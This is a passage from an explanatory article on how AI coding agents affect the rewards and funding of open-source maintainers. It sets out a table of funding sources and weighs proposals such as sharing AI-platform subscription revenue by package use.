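AI may also weaken one of the rewards, reputation, without reducing engagement. *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, a 2026 article on maintainers, asks why employers should value a contribution that someone produced by pointing a tool at a project. If a popular package no longer proves that its author can program, it does less for the author's reputation, even if all its users read the documentation.

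### Maintainers who don't depend on readers

Developers in the model share their code only when the rewards exceed the cost of sharing it. Bleasel points out that some people publish code to make other developers' lives easier and expect nothing back. Lower rewards would not deter these people, but a higher cost of sharing might, since they bear it themselves.

Employers matter more for the totals because the salaries they pay don't depend on engagement. The paper accounts for this with α, the share of rewards that doesn't depend on how people use the software, but doesn't estimate it. It says only that funding from companies and foundations is well below 84% in many parts of open source.

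Carter and Woodward's estimate of $7.7 billion a year gives a rough idea of α. If all of it counts as independent of engagement, α is above 84% as long as the rewards that depend on engagement are worth less than about $1.5 billion a year, and users are no worse off as long as those rewards are worth less than about $14 billion. Nobody has measured them, and doing so would be hard because they include better jobs as well as sales. But on these numbers, open source as a whole could plausibly avoid the 36% loss.

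An average like this hides differences between projects. Companies assign staff to projects they already rely on, so their money doesn't help a new package find its first users. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that they treat packages as differing only in quality, and that infrastructure and applications may fare differently. Salaries on other projects don't help a maintainer who lives on income from templates or consulting.

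Funding from other sources is much smaller and just as uneven. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) compares two foundations' income in 2024. The table shows those figures alongside Carter and Woodward's estimate and the recent rate of giving through GitHub Sponsors. The rows overlap because companies also fund the foundations.

| Source | Amount a year |
|---|---|
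| Staff and contractor time from organisations | about $6.6 billion |
| Money from organisations | about $1.1 billion |
| The part of that money that goes directly to maintainers | about $43 million |
| Linux Foundation | $292 million |
| GitHub Sponsors | about $24 million |
| Apache Software Foundation | $2.4 million |

The Apache Software Foundation, whose projects include DataFusion, takes in less than 1% as much money as the Linux Foundation. Zorz reports that six experts writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals, cite Apache as an example of projects that run on volunteers and sponsorship, and want projects to put more effort into fundraising.

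### Making AI platforms pay

Koren and colleagues propose grants, paid licences and a "Spotify for open source" rather than slowing the adoption of AI. Under the Spotify scheme, AI companies would share subscription revenue with maintainers according to how often agents use each package. They argue that this is technically easy because the platforms already meter tokens and tool calls, and could record which packages an agent loads at little extra cost.

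Sharing subscription revenue with open-source projects would bring in useful money without transforming the field. If a platform charged $20 a month and passed on 5%, ten million customers would generate $120 million a year for the projects. That is five times the current pace of GitHub Sponsors but under 2% of what organisations already contribute. The paper counts 392,828 projects that at least one other project depends on. An even split would give each of them about $305 a year.

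The platforms would divide the money by use, however, and most of it would go to a few projects. Hackaday objects that most artists on Spotify earn almost nothing, and that AI models favour packages that were common in their training data. Unequal payments are not a fault in the economic model, where every user is worth the same amount. Popular packages should therefore earn more, and those with hardly any users aren't worth the cost of sharing. Hackaday's point about favouritism is stronger. If agents are biased towards established packages, as Batikas found for Copilot, paying by use reinforces that bias and leaves new packages with little.

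Counting use fairly would also be hard. A typical commercial application has over a thousand open-source components, and the agent chose only a few by name. If the scheme paid only for those, the developers of the packages they depend on would get nothing. If it paid for all of them, someone could split one package into ten to collect more. People could also have agents install their own packages repeatedly. When an agent writes a function itself instead of installing the package it learned from, there is no use to count.

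Koren told 404 Media that vibe coding depends on open source and that nobody can "just freeze the current state of OSS and live off of that", according to SlashGear's *Looks Like Vibe Coding Is Just As Problematic As Everyone Thought*. AI companies therefore have a shared reason to pay for open source. But each would benefit from a healthy supply of packages whether or not it paid, so none has a reason to go first, and they would have to act together.

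AI companies have supported open source in 2026 by choosing particular projects to help, without metering use. Google and Lovable promised to sponsor Tailwind, Anthropic offers free security scans, and Google's CodeMender agent had already contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025. In the model, such help works by lowering the cost of sharing. It does so only if it saves maintainers more work than it creates, and the 45 scan reports curl received in one email show how easily it can create more.

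Companies that charge for a hosted version, as Supabase does, may already earn as much from people who use their software through AI as from direct users. The author of a date-formatting library has nothing to host, so would need one of the other remedies.
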